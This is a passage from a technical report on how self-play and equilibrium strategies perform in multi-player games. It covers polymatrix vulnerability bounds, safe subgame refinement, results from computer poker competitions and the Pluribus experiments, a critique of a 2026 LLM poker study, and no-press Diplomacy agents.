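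But an equilibrium strategy in such a game may fail to protect its player. Cai and colleagues show this with three players in a row. Player a always shows heads, while b and c choose heads or tails. Player a wins 1 from b if their choices match and loses 1 to b otherwise. In the same way, b wins 1 from c if their choices match and loses 1 to c otherwise. If c shows heads, b earns 0 with either choice. The payoffs to a, b and c are then (−1, 0, 1) if b shows tails, and average (0, 0, 0) if b tosses a coin. Both cases are equilibria, so b can shift 1 from a to c, or back, without changing its own payoff. If b shows heads instead, c loses 1. Player c could guarantee an average of 0 by tossing a coin, but c does not do this in any equilibrium of the game.

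### Offense-Defense

MacQueen and Wright isolate the problem in a game called Offense-Defense. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other. Player 0 either relaxes or defends. An attack on player 0 takes $\beta$ from it if it relaxes and achieves nothing if it defends. Between players 1 and 2, one who attacks the other while the other attacks player 0 wins $\beta$. If they attack each other, or both attack player 0, neither wins anything from the other.

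Suppose players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes. Everyone earns 0. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, it would win $\beta$ from player 0 but lose $\beta$ to player 2, so it has no reason to switch. The same holds for player 2. Player 0 has no reason to defend, because nobody is attacking it. The profile is therefore an equilibrium, but player 0 is safe only because neither attacker gains by switching alone. If both switch to attacking player 0, it loses $2\beta$.

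Player 0 would have been safe had it defended, and it could have done so without lowering its payoff. Regret matching that starts from even probabilities learns to defend here, because the attackers' early random play makes relaxing look bad. But if the attackers are already fighting each other when training starts, player 0 never regrets relaxing. A guarantee that covers every no-regret algorithm has to allow for both outcomes.

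### From stability in each pairwise game to a bound

The equilibrium with a relaxed player 0 is fragile because it is not an equilibrium of the separate pairwise games. In the game against player 0 alone, player 1 would gain $\beta$ by attacking. MacQueen and Wright measure this weakness with $\gamma$. A profile has *stability in each pairwise game* to within $\gamma$ if no player could gain more than $\gamma$ in any one of its pairwise games by changing its strategy, ignoring the effect on its other games. In Offense-Defense, $\gamma=\beta$ for the profile with a relaxed player 0.

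Most games are not exactly polymatrix, so a second number, $\delta$, measures the error of approximating them with a constant-sum polymatrix game. It is the largest difference between any player's payoff in the true game and that player's payoff in the approximating game, denoted $\check u$.

Vulnerability is the difference between two payoffs, and replacing true payoffs with stand-in payoffs changes each of them by at most $\delta$, so

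$$\text{Vul}_i(\sigma)\le\check u_i(\sigma)-\min_{\sigma_{-i}'}\check u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}')+2\delta.$$

In the stand-in game, each opponent affects player $i$ only through their own pairwise game. The opponents can therefore do their worst without coordinating, and the minimum splits into one minimum per opponent:

$$\text{Vul}_i(\sigma)\le\sum_{j\ne i}\Big[\check u_{ij}(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)-\min_{\sigma_j'}\check u_{ij}(\sigma_i,\sigma_j')\Big]+2\delta.$$

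Each bracket is player $i$'s possible loss in a two-player constant-sum game, where whatever $i$ loses, $j$ gains. Stability limits that gain to $\gamma$. With $n-1$ opponents,

$$\text{Vul}_i(\sigma)\le(n-1)\gamma+2\delta.$$

For Offense-Defense this gives $2\beta$, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

Applied to a whole poker game, the bound is nearly worthless. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, proved that $\delta$ is at least 1 in three-player Kuhn poker. Hold player 3's strategy fixed and let players 1 and 2 each switch between two plans, a and b. In a polymatrix game, player 1's switch changes player 3's payoff by the same amount whatever player 2 does, so player 3's payoffs satisfy

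$$u_3(b,a)-u_3(a,a)=u_3(b,b)-u_3(a,b).$$

Li and Huang found plans in Kuhn poker for which the left-hand side is −2.667 and the right-hand side is 1.333, a difference of 4. The two sides are equal in any polymatrix game, so a polymatrix approximation of Kuhn poker must get at least one of the four payoffs wrong by 1 or more. Unless $\gamma$ is zero, the bound on vulnerability then exceeds 2 antes per hand, which is the most anyone can lose.

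MacQueen and Wright therefore prove a local version, which needs the stand-in to be accurate only for strategies the players might use. Their example is Bad Card, a game in which one player receives a bad card and two receive good ones. If the player with the bad card stays in, that player wins $\beta$ when both opponents fold and loses $\beta$ otherwise. The game is not polymatrix, because one opponent's fold makes a difference only if the other folds too. Folding a good card is always a mistake, though, and if nobody does it, the game splits exactly into two-player games. No-regret learners drop strictly dominated actions like this one, so their strategies end up in the part of the game where the bound is useful, but an opponent who folds good cards takes play outside that part.

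### Decomposing Leduc poker

MacQueen and Wright tested whether learned strategies in poker occupy such a region. They trained 30 CFR+ profiles for three-player Leduc poker, each from slightly different random starting regrets. Choosing each seat's strategy from any of the 30 profiles gives 27,000 possible match-ups. A second program then searched for a constant-sum polymatrix game that reproduced the payoffs of these match-ups and kept the trained profiles stable in each pairwise game. It started with all pairwise payoffs at zero. In each of 200 rounds, it computed best responses in the pairwise games and adjusted the pairwise payoffs to match the poker payoffs more closely and make the profiles more stable.

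MacQueen and Wright repeated the whole procedure 30 times, with new profiles each time. They also measured vulnerability directly by playing the strategies in each batch against one another. Amounts are in antes per hand.

| Quantity | Average | Range over 30 batches |
|---|---|---|
| δ, error of the pairwise stand-in | 0.009 | 0.006 to 0.021 |
| γ, instability in the pairwise games | 0.004 | 0.003 to 0.009 |
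| Bound divided by observed vulnerability | 2.51 | 1.89 to 3.05 |

With three players, the bound is $2\gamma+2\delta$, or about 0.026. The observed vulnerability was around 0.01, which is small compared with the 0.44 antes per hand that the last seat is worth in this game. Players who learned separately with CFR+ could evidently play one another without much loss.

For contrast, MacQueen and Wright decomposed a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Chance picks A or B, and only player 1 sees which. Player 1 sends one of two signals, and players 2 and 3 then each choose a or b. Everyone earns 1 if both choices match the letter chance picked, and 0 otherwise. Each signal can come to mean either letter. Of 30 CFR runs, some runs produced one convention and some the other. Players from runs with different conventions misunderstood each other,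 and vulnerability was about 1, the whole payoff.

The decomposition of Hanabi gave $\delta=0.5$ and $\gamma\approx0$, for a bound of 1. The paper's summary describes both numbers as much higher than in Leduc, but this is true only of $\delta$. The best polymatrix game the program found pays every player 0.5 whatever they do. It is perfectly stable because nobody can gain by switching strategies, but it is useless as a description of Hanabi. In the majority game, the players and actions are interchangeable, so the closest polymatrix game also pays everyone the same constant, with an error of 3/4.

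The small Leduc bound could likewise mean only that the tested strategies all earn about the same in a given seat, because constant payoffs always make $\gamma$ zero and $\delta$ half the spread between the highest and lowest payoffs. The observed vulnerability is only 0.01, so constant payoffs might fit nearly as well as the pairwise games did. Comparing the two fits would show how much of the bound is due to pairwise structure.

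### From trained opponents to strangers

The 0.026 bound applies only to opponents who use strategies from the same batch. One algorithm produced all of these strategies from nearly the same starting point. The batch with the most varied strategies also had the highest vulnerability, but none of the strategies folds every hand or calls every bet. Covering weak players would require adding their strategies to the match-ups and refitting the pairwise games, which might make $\delta$ much larger. The earlier Kuhn poker calculations are a reason for caution, because two crude opponents there made the first player lose ten times as much as a neighbour who kept to an equilibrium did.

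MacQueen and Wright offer no measurements for hold'em, but they conjecture that self-play with regret minimisation does well in the multi-player game because good players, whether professionals or programs, stay in a part of it where $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are low. This is plausible, since good players fold most of their hands early and many pots come down to two of them. At a table with two habitual callers, more pots involve three or more players, and a bad call can transfer money from the best hand to the second best, as Carol's did in the limit hold'em example. If the conjecture is right, the guarantee is weakest at the kind of table where a strong player expects to make the most money.

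### Refining a strategy during play

Some programs, such as Libratus, refine their blueprint during play by solving part of the game tree again, called a *subgame*. Any bound for the blueprint may no longer apply to the refined strategy.

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) summarises a solution to this problem for two players. "Unsafe" solving assumes that the opponent reached the subgame by following the blueprint. An opponent who arrives with a different selection of hands may then do better against the refined strategy than against the blueprint. Safe methods solve a modified subgame in which the opponent, with each possible hand, can either play on or take the payoff the blueprint would have given. A strategy that solves this modified game is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

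With more players the safety proof fails, because one opponent's gain need not come from the player who is refining. Li and Huang show the difficulty in a game where Alice picks the old action or a new one, Bob stays or dodges, and Carol has no choice to make:

| Alice | Bob | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Carol's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old action | Stays or dodges | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New action | Stays | 0 | −1 | 1 |
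| New action | Dodges | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the blueprint, Alice uses the old action and Bob stays, which is an equilibrium. The new action earns Alice just as much while Bob stays, so a refinement may switch to it. Bob then loses 1 to Carol, which he could avoid by dodging, so the best-response gap rises from 0 to 1. A safety check limited to Bob would miss the problem, because the most he can earn is still 0. The change appears in Carol's payoff, which is 1 higher than in the blueprint.

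Li and Huang's certificate adds up the effects on everybody. If one player refines a blueprint $\sigma^0$ into $\sigma^1$ inside a subgame, then

$$\text{gap}(\sigma^1)\le\text{gap}(\sigma^0)+A+\eta+\sum_q M_q+\Theta.$$

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $A$ | The most that the refining player could gain inside the subgame against opponents who follow the blueprint |
| $\eta$ | The part of that gain which the refined strategy still misses |
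| $M_q$ | How much more opponent $q$ could earn inside the subgame than the blueprint promised it, weighted by how likely the other players and chance are to bring play there |
| $\Theta$ | How far the refinement could change the players' total payoff; zero in any constant-sum game |

The proof tracks each player's incentive to switch, which is its best-response payoff minus its current payoff. For opponent $j$, the refinement raises the best-response payoff by at most $M_j$. In a constant-sum game, $j$'s current payoff falls by the others' total gain. The refining player gains $A-\eta$, and each other opponent $k$ gains at most $M_k$. Opponent $j$'s incentive therefore rises by at most $A-\eta+\sum_q M_q$, and the refining player's own incentive rises by at most $\eta$. In the example, $A$, $\eta$, $\Theta$ and Bob's term are zero and Carol's is 1, so the certificate gives the exact increase.

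### How often refinement raises the gap

Li and Huang tested the certificate on three-player Kuhn poker and six-card Leduc poker. Their blueprints ranged from good to deliberately poor. They compared three ways of refining the blueprints: an exact best response to the blueprint, the standard two-player safe method, and a version of that method that corrects each hand's probability of reaching the subgame. They called an update harmful if it raised the best-response gap by more than 0.02 antes. For the check, they used a sharper form of the certificate that also accounts for each player's incentive to switch before the update.

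| Game | Method | Harmful updates | Updates the check accepted | Refining player's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response | 80% | 5% | 0.016 |
| Kuhn | Standard safe method | 29% | 41% | 0.008 |
| Kuhn | Corrected probabilities | 20% | 43% | 0.009 |
| Leduc | Best response | 12% | 80% | 0.006 |
| Leduc | Standard safe method | 2% | 86% | 0.003 |
| Leduc | Corrected probabilities | 2% | 87% | 0.003 |

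The check rejected every harmful update, and a program that kept its blueprint after each rejection never raised the gap by more than 0.0182. The check also rejected many harmless updates. With the standard method in Kuhn, 71% of all updates were harmless but the check accepted only 41%, so it rejected about 30% unnecessarily. At zero tolerance, it accepted none of the Kuhn updates and about half of the Leduc updates.

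An easier precaution is to move only part of the way from the blueprint to the refined strategy. In Kuhn poker, moving a quarter of the way reduced the share of harmful updates from 29% to 2%, but it also cut the refining player's average gain to a quarter.

In six-player Kuhn poker, the standard safe method was harmful in 36% of updates. Refining the strategy took a median of 170 minutes, and computing the certificate took under half a minute. Calculating the gap exactly took about as long as computing the certificate, so the certificate saves no time in games this small. It becomes worthwhile when the subgame is a small part of a large game. When Li and Huang enlarged everything except the subgame, computing the certificate still took 2 milliseconds, while the time for an exact calculation rose from 2 to 145 milliseconds.

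Li and Huang suggest attaching the check to programs such as Pluribus, but the theorem applies only when one player's strategy changes at a time and the subgame runs to the end of the hand. In large games, programs often have to stop searching early and estimate the value of what remains. An opponent's best response may then lie outside the continuations that the estimate allowed for, and the certificate could understate the danger. Extending the certificate to such searches is still an open problem.

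### A small gap is not a small loss

The best-response gap is also the wrong measure for a player worried about losing to unknown opponents. It covers only one player changing strategy at a time, and it can rise even when a player's refinement only improves her play. In another of Li and Huang's examples, Bob can leave at once and win 1 from Alice, or enter a subgame where Alice chooses between a draw and winning 1 from Bob. In the blueprint, Bob enters and Alice takes the draw. If Alice refines her strategy and takes the win, Bob's possible gain from leaving grows from 1 to 2, so the gap doubles. Yet Alice earns more when Bob enters, and her worst case is still losing 1 when he leaves.

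The opposite error is more serious for a player facing several weak or unpredictable opponents. Suppose the blueprint in Offense-Defense has player 0 defend while players 1 and 2 attack each other, and a refinement changes "defend" to "relax". Both profiles are equilibria, so the gap stays at zero. Player 0 earns 0 either way, and neither opponent could earn more than its blueprint value as long as the other keeps to the blueprint. All four terms of the certificate are therefore zero, and the check would accept the update even at zero tolerance, although the update raises player 0's vulnerability from 0 to $2\beta$.

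## Evidence from multi-player poker

No theorem predicts how a strategy learned through self-play will do against several unfamiliar opponents at once, so researchers have tested such strategies in actual games. One question is whether the program at least breaks even, which is an equal share of the total winnings when the house takes no fee. Another is whether it wins as much as some other player could have in the same seat, which it may fail to do even if it makes a profit. Both answers depend on who else is playing. A profit against professionals, for example, is weak evidence of how a program would do against two players who call every bet.

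### Total winnings and successive elimination

The Annual Computer Poker Competition introduced three-player limit hold'em in 2009 and used two scoring rules. Under both, every program plays every pair of rivals. Under the *total bankroll* rule, a program's score is its average win rate against all those pairs. Under the *instant runoff* rule, the organisers drop the program with the lowest average, recalculate the scores without its matches, and repeat until three programs remain. The program that does best in the match between those three wins.

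The bankroll rule favours programs that win a lot from the weakest entrants. A runoff winner needs only a moderate profit from them but has to beat the two strongest survivors. The organisers intended the runoff to reward strategies that are hard to exploit. However, the survivors are particular programs that nobody designed to attack the winner, so the runoff does not measure the winner's worst-case performance.

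Abou Risk and Szafron ran their own tournament, in which the two rules produced different winners. Three of the seven entrants were produced by CFR. PR2 sorted its hands into two classes in each betting round, above and below average, and took into account the classes from earlier rounds. IR16S and IR16L used 16 classes per round and did not use the earlier ones. They differed only in training, which took 20 million iterations for IR16S and 43 million for IR16L. The fourth entrant, Poki, had won the 2008 multi-player event by combining expert rules with simulations against a model of its opponents. The last three, Always-Call, Always-Raise, and Probe, ignored their cards, and Probe called or raised at random.

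Each group of three played 1.2 million hands, with the same cards dealt in all six seating orders. PR2 easily won on total bankroll with 530 mbb per hand, ahead of IR16S with 341, IR16L with 333 and Poki with 327. In the last round of the runoff, played between the three CFR programs, IR16L won 50 mbb per hand, IR16S won 48 and PR2 lost 98.

### CFR programs among players who ignore their cards

The individual matches provide some of the most direct evidence of how a CFR strategy performs against mixed, weak opponents. The table gives each program's win rate in mbb per hand. Most of the 95% margins in the tournament were within 10, and the widest, about 39, occurred in matches that included both Always-Raise and Probe.

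| The two opponents | IR16L | PR2 | Poki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Call and Always-Raise | 441 | 1,086 | 1,197 |
| Always-Call and Probe | 731 | 899 | 936 |
| Always-Raise and Probe | −725 | 734 | −150 |
| IR16S and Always-Call | 503 | 401 | 545 |
| IR16S and Always-Raise | 393 | 759 | 323 |
| IR16S and Probe | 515 | 624 | 190 |

IR16L made money in 14 of its 15 match-ups, but it did not usually win the most. Against Always-Call and Always-Raise, it won little more than a third of what Poki won.

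IR16L's one loss was 725 mbb per hand against Always-Raise and Probe, when folding every hand would have lost only 500. Always-Call came within 4 mbb of breaking even against the same pair, as expected of a player who never folds against two opponents whose bets don't depend on their cards. To do worse than folding at once, IR16L must have put in more chips and then lost them, most likely by folding later in the hand. In self-play, a player who keeps raising tends to have a strong hand, so folding a middling one is often correct, but here the raises carried no information. Longer training did not help, since IR16S, which trained for less time, lost only 636. Abou Risk and Szafron suggest that the extra iterations may have made the program safer but less able to exploit weak play. They do not explain why PR2, the crudest of the CFR programs, won 734.

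Neither opponent caused the trouble alone. IR16L won at least 355 in every other match with Always-Raise and at least 506 in every other match with Probe. In a polymatrix game this could not happen. With every seating order counted equally, IR16L's result would be the sum of one amount for each opponent. If we took four opponents and split them into two pairs, its results against the two pairs would therefore add up to the same total however we made the split. For four of the opponents in this tournament, the totals are far apart:

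| How the four opponents are paired | IR16L's results | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Always-Raise with Always-Call, Probe with PR2 | 441 + 506 | 947 |
| Always-Raise with PR2, Probe with Always-Call | 355 + 731 | 1,086 |
| Always-Raise with Probe, Always-Call with PR2 | −725 + 516 | −209 |

Abou Risk and Szafron also ran a tournament without the three players who ignored their cards. The new entrants were versions of PR2 and IR16L that switched to a separately computed two-player strategy if somebody folded in the first betting round. For IR16L against Poki, PR2 and two of its own variants, the same calculation gives totals of 115, 116 and 121. Each result has a margin of error of up to 9, so these totals are consistent with a game that splits into pairs. That fits MacQueen and Wright's conjecture about good players, although two variants of the same program are not very diverse opponents.

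The second tournament produced the same ranking under both scoring rules. Evidently the scoring rule matters most when some entrants are very weak. IR16L came first with 57 mbb per hand and won every match-up, while PR2 fell from first place to sixth. The two-player strategies improved PR2 but made IR16L worse.

### The competition from 2009 to 2013

Five teams entered seven programs in the 2009 competition. IR16L and the better of its two variants finished first and second under both rules, winning 319 and 299 mbb per hand. Each event used 660,000 hands, and the 95% margins of error for individual match-ups were between 6 and 8 mbb per hand. The organisers excluded matches with two programs from the same team, so the top two programs never played each other.

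IR16L, the winner, made much of its profit from one rival, the University of Michigan's Bluechip. It averaged 410 in the four match-ups that included Bluechip and 246 in the other five. IR16L was clearly better than this field, but its overall average of 319 would be a poor forecast of its results against other opponents.

Gibson led development of the University of Alberta's three-player programs for the next four competitions and reports that they won six of seven events. The table gives win rates in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, with 95% confidence margins. The runoff figures come from the final match between three programs.

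| Year | Bankroll: Alberta | Bankroll: best rival | Runoff: Alberta | Runoff: runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 248 ± 45 | 116 ± 50 | 75 ± 6 | −18 ± 7 |
| 2011 | 171 ± 23 | 266 ± 24 | 24 ± 10 | −5 ± 9 |
| 2012 | 28 ± 5 | −4 ± 7 | 23 ± 8 | −9 ± 9 |
| 2013 | not reported | not reported | 49 ± 14 | −9 ± 9 |

In 2011 the two rules again had different winners. The program Sartre won the most in total and also led the first round of the runoff, with 243 against Alberta's 204. The weakest entrant in that round lost 530 mbb per hand, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. Sartre's lead shrank as the organisers removed the weak programs, and it had disappeared by the third round. Alberta won the final.

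Alberta had built a special program for the 2011 bankroll event to win more from weak opponents. During play, the program estimated which of two fixed strategies was doing better and switched between them. One had done moderately well against weak programs in preliminary tests, and the other had won the previous year's runoff. This small amount of adaptation was not enough to beat Sartre.

The bankroll figures are a poor measure of how much the programs improved. Gibson later played Alberta's five runoff entries from 2009 to 2013 against one another, and each new entry did better than its predecessor, by 10 to 20 mbb per hand. Alberta's total winnings fell from 248 in 2010 to 28 in 2012 even though the later program was stronger. Only four programs entered the 2012 bankroll event, and none of them lost heavily.

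The programs became stronger mainly through finer abstractions. The 2009 programs used up to 155 million information sets, and the 2013 runoff entry used more than 38 billion. Gibson still thought modelling opponents could improve the programs greatly, but knew of no method that was fast and robust enough.

### An exact equilibrium against student programs

Ganzfried and colleagues doubted that the competition could settle whether equilibrium play works with three players. It had few entrants, some possibly mediocre, and nobody knew whether the winning strategies were close to an equilibrium. They resolved the second doubt by testing an exact equilibrium strategy in three-player Kuhn poker, where it finished first against ten student programs.

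The equilibrium player played 180,000 hands against each of the 45 possible pairs of opponents, for a total of 8.1 million hands. The published table has no error bars, but the rules of the game limit the size of the error. A player can win at most four chips in a hand and lose at most two, so the standard deviation cannot exceed about 2.8 chips per hand. If the hands were independent, the standard error over 8.1 million of them would be at most 0.001 chips. The lead over the runner-up was 0.003 chips, so luck with the cards probably does not explain it. The more serious problem is still that the published totals do not add up to zero.

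Ganzfried and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second equilibrium strategy, which bluffs and calls more often in some seats. Like the first, it won 281,000 chips to the nearest thousand, so the choice between the two equilibria evidently made no difference against these opponents.

The experiment compared total winnings, as the bankroll rule does. Some of the programs that finished behind the equilibrium strategy modelled their opponents or were produced by CFR. This result is better evidence on profit than a comparison of the equilibrium strategy's winnings with zero, but it shows only that the students' programs did not earn more. A later Bayesian program by Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick earned more than exact equilibrium players in the same game.

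### Pluribus against professionals

Pluribus faced much stronger opposition. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) tested it in six-player no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. In one format, a single copy played against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won at least a million dollars at poker. In the other, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played alone against five copies. The table gives the results in mbb per hand, with two-sided intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

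| | Five humans, one Pluribus | One human, five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 10,000 | 10,000 (5,000 per human) |
| Pluribus's advantage | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Standard error | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| 95% interval | −1 to 97 | 3 to 62 |
| One-tailed p-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |

The first format tests whether Pluribus can compete with strong players who have not trained with it. Over 12 days, the professionals knew which player was Pluribus and could track each opponent's habits because every player kept the same alias. They earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on their results, and Brown and Sandholm asked them not to collude. Pluribus's results were fairly steady throughout, which suggests that nobody found a large weakness.

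The second format is closer to a test of the best-response gap, since one player departs from the strategy while the other five keep to it. To reduce the effect of luck, Brown and Sandholm replayed each hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result. The advantage in the table is therefore how much worse the humans did than Pluribus would have done in their place. Ferguson was behind by 25 mbb per hand (standard error 20) and Elias by 40 (standard error 22). Neither found a profitable deviation, but a computed best response might be profitable, so the result puts no upper limit on the gap.

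#### The correction for luck

Pluribus lost chips overall to the five professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives its uncorrected result as −70 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 88. This is consistent with Brown and Sandholm's supplement, where the figures for the 13 humans, after a mild correction by Brown and Sandholm, add up to a profit of about 73 mbb per hand at Pluribus's expense.

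The positive result comes from AIVAT, the luck correction that GTO Wizard also uses. It reduced the standard error from 88 to 25, as much as playing 12 times as many hands would have. The correction is unbiased whatever value estimates it uses, provided that the researchers fix them before seeing the hands. When Kim and Sandholm instead fitted the estimates to the published Pluribus hands, all 14 players appeared to win about 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. They know of no published study that made this mistake, and they say that the Pluribus result was correct.

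Outsiders cannot repeat the full correction, because it requires the probability of every action Pluribus might have taken. Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the cards. Their estimates ranged from −98 to −22, with standard errors of 75 to 99, and are too imprecise to contradict the published 48.

Pluribus's corrected win rate was 4.8 bb/100, close to the rate Provost and colleagues give as typical of strong professionals. Its opponents were unusually good. The experiment is good evidence that self-play can produce a strategy that does not lose to strong players. No other program played in Pluribus's place against the same people, so we cannot tell whether an adaptive program would have won more.

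#### Why Pluribus does not adapt

Pluribus started with a blueprint strategy computed by a sampled form of CFR, which took eight days on one 64-core server. It follows the blueprint for most of the first betting round, then searches for a better strategy for its current situation. Brown and Sandholm set out to build a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals, rather than one that plays an equilibrium.

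They give two reasons for keeping the strategy fixed. Adapting would have let opponents exploit the program in turn, and existing methods of adapting needed far too many hands to compete with people outside small games. Both reasons are stronger against professionals than against weak players. Professionals make few large errors and can set traps, while a player who calls every bet reveals that habit within a few dozen hands.

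The search makes some allowance for opponents who play differently. When it stops looking ahead, it assumes each remaining player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five and then rescales the probabilities. An unbalanced plan does badly against at least one of these strategies, so the search tends to avoid it.

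However, Pluribus estimates what cards the others hold by assuming that they have played as it would have. This assumption is reasonable against professionals but would be badly wrong against Always-Raise, since every raise would increase Pluribus's estimate of the chance that Always-Raise held a strong hand. IR16L probably lost its 725 mbb per hand through a mistake of this kind. Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus only against strong humans, so it is unknown whether the search would have protected it at a table with Always-Raise.

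### A six-player comparison from 2026

Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, put a CFR program at six-player tables with a mixture of other agents, which is almost exactly the situation this report examines. They first trained their own agent, a small language model called ISO-LLM, on expert hands. They then trained a second model to predict the long-run value of actions and used its scores to improve ISO-LLM's play against varied opponents. SFT-LLM is the same language model trained only on the expert hands, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning method.

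| Agent | Winnings (bb/100) | Reported exploitability (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| ISO-LLM | +15.8 | 5.2 |
| PPO | +5.6 | 7.1 |
| SFT-LLM | +3.1 | 8.4 |
| CFR | +1.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −6.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | −8.2 | 12.5 |

CFR has the lowest reported exploitability but makes only a small profit. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that equilibrium play is less effective against a varied group of non-equilibrium opponents. The explanation is plausible, and Abou Risk and Szafron's matches support it, but the new figures add very little support.

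#### Sampling error

The winnings are averages over 10,000 hands. Xia and colleagues say that they calculated standard errors across several random seeds and seating orders, but the paper does not print them. Pluribus's matches provide a substitute, because they used the same game and the same stacks. A standard error of 88 mbb over 10,000 hands implies a standard deviation of

$$88\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=8{,}800\text{ mbb},$$

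or 8.8 big blinds per hand. For the six professionals who played the most hands, Brown and Sandholm's supplement implies similar values, between 7.3 and 10.0. The standard error of a win rate over 10,000 hands is then 8.8 bb/100, and the 95% margin is about 17 bb/100 in either direction.

On this estimate, none of the seven agents' results differs reliably from zero. The gap between CFR and PPO is 4.4 bb/100, while the standard error of the difference between two independent results is about 12. Even the gap of 14.6 between ISO-LLM and CFR is little more than one standard error. Dealing the same cards to every agent would reduce the error by an unknown amount, but loose players who often bet their whole stacks would increase it.

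When six copies of ISO-LLM played one another, the agent's reported winnings were +1.5 bb/100, although by symmetry the true figure must be zero. That error alone is larger than CFR's entire reported profit.

#### Figures that do not fit together

The paper also breaks down winnings by the size of the final pot. ISO-LLM earned the most in pots of more than 50 big blinds, where it averaged 0.060 big blinds per hand, or 6 bb/100. But its overall result in the main table is 15.8 bb/100, and an average over all hands cannot be higher than the average in the best category. The other four agents in the breakdown have the same problem. For example, PPO is listed at 1.4 bb/100 in its best category and 5.6 overall, and CFR at 0.6 and 1.2.

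The exploitability figures are even harder to interpret. An exact best response is out of reach in this game, and Xia and colleagues do not say what they calculated instead. The figures are unlikely to be worst-case losses. GPT-4o lost 8.2 bb/100 (82 mbb per hand) in play, so taken at face value, its worst-case loss is at least that large, but its reported exploitability is 12.5. Sampling error could explain one such mismatch, but the figures also look too low compared with results from the two-player game, where Lisý and Bowling's simple attacker won thousands of mbb per hand from competition programs. An exploitability of 3.8 for a CFR program in the six-player game would be extraordinary, and the paper gives no details that could explain it, such as the program's abstraction, its number of iterations or whether it searched during play.

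#### Who was at the table

The paper does not list the opponents behind the main results. For ISO-LLM alone, a separate table gives the winnings against several known groups:

| The five opponents | ISO-LLM's winnings (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| Five PPO | +18.6 |
| Three PPO, two SFT-LLM | +16.2 |
| One GPT-4o, two PPO, two SFT-LLM | +14.1 |
| Three PPO, two CFR | +12.4 |

The figure is lowest for the group with two CFR programs, as we would expect if those programs are harder to exploit. But the highest figure is only 6.2 bb/100 more, a difference well within the likely error. Xia and colleagues did not test CFR at the same series of tables, which would have been the most useful comparison. ISO-LLM may also have had an advantage if its training opponents resembled those in the test, since CFR trained only against itself.

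The language models were already old when the paper appeared in February 2026. Newer models lost far less than GPT-4 in Provost and colleagues' two-player benchmark, so a result for GPT-4o does not show how a current model would do at a six-player table.

A larger experiment could settle the comparison between CFR and PPO. With a standard deviation of 8.8 big blinds per hand, confirming a difference of 4.4 bb/100 at the 95% level would take roughly 300,000 hands for each agent. The experimenters know both agents' action probabilities, so they could use AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck on the results. If it worked as well as it did for Pluribus, about 25,000 hands each would be enough.

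## Evidence from Diplomacy, Hanabi and other games

Hold'em may be an unusually easy multi-player game for a program trained by self-play. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reasoning* that most players fold in the opening round, so two people usually play out the hand. Players also don't need one another's help to win a pot, and self-play has done much worse in games where they do.

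### Diplomacy without negotiation

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Of its 75 provinces, 34 contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of these wins. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so the only hidden information is what the other players are about to do. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. The scores always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum and an equal share is 1/7, or 14.3%.

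An attack usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. The support counts only if it names the exact move the attacker orders. Two players who want to attack a third must therefore guess, without speaking, which of them will move and which will support. Either arrangement works if both expect it. The victim's loss depends on the combination of the two orders, so Diplomacy does not split into pairwise games.

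In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play alone. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders, so one neural network proposes a few dozen candidates for each player and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. DORA chooses its orders by running regret matching on the game limited to these candidates, and both networks learn from the result. DORA also tries changing the orders of neighbouring units to find good orders that the first network did not propose.

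In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against five of the best human players. For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent at a table with six copies of another. DipNet imitates human players. SearchBot, by Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021), also learned from human games but improves its moves with a one-step search based on regret minimisation. It ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website. HumanDNVI-NPU learned by self-play, with a method close to DORA's, but started from networks trained on human games. The table gives the lone agent's average score in per cent.

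| Lone agent | Against six DipNet | Against six SearchBot | Against six DORA | Against six HumanDNVI-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

DORA scored more than an equal share against six DipNets, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much as DORA against the same opponents. Against six SearchBots, DORA scored slightly less than an equal share, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

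### Incompatible habits

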